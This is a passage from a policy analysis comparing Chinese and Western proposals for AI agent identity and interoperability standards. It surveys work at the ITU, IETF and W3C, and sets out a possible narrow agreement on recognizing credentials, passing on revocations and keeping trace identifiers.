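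The text omits revocation, stop signals and audit logs, as well as who would write the standards, by when, and how countries would settle disputes. CADE's *China proposes global cooperation initiative for AI agents* (2026), from a project on digital governance, notes that the initiative isn't a binding agreement. Diplomatic texts of this length rarely contain technical rules, and China's own documents provide for suspending and revoking agents, so the omissions don't show that China opposes such measures. But a government could endorse all ten points without promising to honour revocations.

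The regulator also asks countries to respect one another's governance models and data protection laws, and to avoid exporting rules in one direction. Under these terms, China could keep its national identity registry and still support standards that work across borders. This fits the passport model fairly well, since each country controls its own system for issuing passports.

Neither the US government nor the European Union appears to have responded officially.

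### What American and European observers want

American officials also say they want agents from different countries to work together, but they want industry to write the standards. Digital Watch's *U.S. AI Standards Shaping the Future of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a February panel in India with officials from the White House and Commerce Department and representatives of four American AI companies. Sihao Huang, a White House adviser, argued that the World Wide Web succeeded because it used open protocols that the United States supported, while centralized networks tied to particular countries never grew as large.

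The head of the Commerce Department's AI standards centre told the same audience that brake lights are red because industry agreed on the colour, not because a government required it. But US safety regulations require red brake lights. The example shows how a voluntary standard can later become law, as China plans to do with its identity codes.

Washington also wants to lead in international standards bodies, which FDD says Chinese organizations often dominate. By 2024, China belonged to 763 ISO committees, more than any other country, according to figures cited in Shotaro Nagino's chapter of *Technology Standards as Foreign Policy* (Gorman, Kamath and colleagues, 2026). If China takes its agent protocols to ISO, the ITU and the electrical standards body IEC, as SESEC expects, they might do better there than WAPI did, because China now has more influence and has published the protocol documents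 openly.

### Where both sides already meet

Several bodies have started work on agents, but Chinese and American organizations don't take part equally in all of it.

| Body | Work on agents | Known participants | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITU | Trust and identity for people and agents | Open to specialists from any sector | First meeting planned for November 2026 |
| ITU | Requirements for agents to work together | Ant Group, Huawei, Alibaba and ZTE | Due in December 2027 |
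| IETF | Managing sessions and context between agents | Cisco, Nokia, Huawei, China Mobile and Alibaba | Working group proposed in July 2026 |
| W3C | Community group on agent protocols | Co-chaired by the founder of China's ANP community | Early discussion |

The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, announced its trust and identity group on July 9, eight days before China's proposal. The group will study how people and agents can identify each other and how agents can stay accountable and under human control, according to CADE's *ITU launches focus group on trust and identity for autonomous AI agents* (2026). This work is closer to safety than the other projects in the table. But binding rules are a long way off. The Next Web's *UN’s digital agency launches an initiative to make AI agents trustworthy* (2026) explains that an ITU focus group gathers experts before any formal standard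 exists.

*Technical Requirements for AI Agent Interoperability* (ITU, 2025) lists only Chinese supporters for the ITU's other project. If American companies don't join, the project could produce an international standard that their products don't follow.

ISO and IEC have a joint committee on AI, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, but it doesn't appear to have a public project on connecting agents. The American standards body ANSI held the committee's secretariat in October 2024, according to *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024). A secretariat organizes the work but can't decide the outcome, so China and the United States would both need other countries' votes.

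The best evidence of practical cooperation comes from the IETF. In March it held a coordination session on agents in Shenzhen. Internet Society's *Coordinating Agent To Agent List of efforts (catalist)* (2026) describes the session as a way to survey work at W3C, the Linux Foundation and elsewhere. At the Vienna meeting in July, engineers from Cisco, Nokia, Huawei, China Mobile and Alibaba jointly argued for a new working group. They proposed a shared way to manage long interactions between agents, including cancelling part of a job, such as the hotel booking for a trip but not the flight.

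The audience supported a working group by 154 to 51 in a non-binding show of hands, but rejected the proposed scope by 124 to 38. Only 42 people said they would implement the resulting protocols, while 28 said they would not and 40 had no opinion. One participant asked why the MCP and A2A communities would rebuild their systems on a new foundation. The IETF can coordinate with those projects but has no authority over them.

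The engineers in Vienna disagreed about whether the problem was specific to AI, how much the work should cover, and whether authorization could pass safely through a chain of agents. Their objections had little to do with nationality. The proposers left identity and authorization mostly to other IETF groups, so even a successful working group might not settle the safety questions.

### What a narrow agreement could cover

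An agreement on safety could leave most of each protocol alone and cover three promises.

To recognize each other's credentials, ecosystems would each publish their issuers' keys and accept a valid credential from another ecosystem as proof that an agent is registered there. A business could still refuse to deal with the agent, just as a country can refuse entry to someone with a valid passport.

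**Passing on revocations.** Each issuer would tell the other ecosystem when it withdraws one of its own credentials. Interpol's database of lost and stolen passports works in a similar way, since only the issuing country can add a document to it. The parties would have to decide how quickly to send notices and what a recipient must do about them, which would be harder than sharing keys. At the Vienna meeting, Pamela Dingle warned that a session is easy to start but hard to revoke, especially if the agent is no longer available.

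Companies in each ecosystem could promise to store any trace identifier they receive from the other with their own records, even if they start a new trace. This promise would probably be the easiest to keep, because a common format already exists and no records would have to cross a border. But Brian Trammell pointed out in Vienna that such identifiers work only in closed environments.

Both governments are already working on some of these subjects. China's proposal calls for more research on agents' identities, and NIST's initiative covers authentication, limits on permissions, and logging, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Neither government has publicly offered to honour the other's revocations.

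All three promises also depend on someone being responsible for the agent. Naveed Ihsanullah asked in Vienna whether anyone planned to record a lasting owner, since sessions end and credentials expire. If nobody does, a business could recognize an agent's credential, learn that its issuer has revoked it, and trace what the agent did, but have nobody to hold responsible.

### Registries, surveillance and trade

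An obvious objection to recognizing Chinese credentials is that the state controls the identity registries and could order one to suspend a foreign company's agents for political reasons. China replies that countries should respect each other's systems of governance, and that its documents fill a gap nobody else had filled. It could add that private companies also follow government orders, as when US trade rules cut Huawei's new phones off from Google's services. A narrow agreement wouldn't give a Chinese registry any power over agents registered elsewhere. But an American company operating in China would still need a code once the codes became mandatory.

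Critics could also fear that a system for identifying agents would be used to watch their users. Both sides have had such suspicions. Some ISO members worried about a back door in WAPI, and Gao reports that China told its government offices to use a Chinese version of Linux because it feared back doors in Microsoft's software. The passport directory avoids part of the surveillance problem, as revocation lists do, because members download the keys in advance. Nagino wants democracies to write privacy protections into standards for surveillance products, while under China's proposal, countries would respect each other's data laws. This disagreement would make it hard to agree on what agents' logs should contain, but it matters much less for an identifier that is only a random number.

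According to Geopolitechs, China doesn't want the next generation of AI infrastructure to rest entirely on foreign technology. On the panel in India, Anthropic's Michael Sellitto argued that MCP reduces lock-in because customers can change models without rewriting their connections. That addresses dependence on one company, but not on American companies as a group. Open licences help more, because Chinese developers could keep using their copies of MCP even if the US government restricted new cooperation.

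Western companies have a similar complaint about Chinese standards. Nagino notes that Huawei holds nearly two-thirds of the patents on polar codes, an error-correction method in the global 5G standard, so competitors have had to pay it licence fees. After the WAPI dispute, China promised to follow ISO's recommendation that patent holders license standards on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, which limit the fees but do not remove them.

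The trade argument of 2004 will probably return if China makes its identity codes mandatory. China makes the same accusation in reverse. *China's vision for global AI governance* (2026), from Tsinghua University's research centre CISS, argues that AI governance should not become a tool of technological containment.

Nagino's advice partly supports that accusation. He urges Japan, the United States and Europe to prepare to refuse international standards that harm their economic security, and to use their combined markets to establish alternatives. His defence is that Western governments excluded Huawei's 5G equipment only after operators had installed it, which made replacing it very expensive.

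If both sides reserve the right to reject an agreed standard, their negotiators have a good reason to separate safety rules from disputes over market share. A promise to pass on revocations gives neither side's companies an obvious commercial advantage, but a rule about whose registry an agent must join could decide which companies are allowed to sell.
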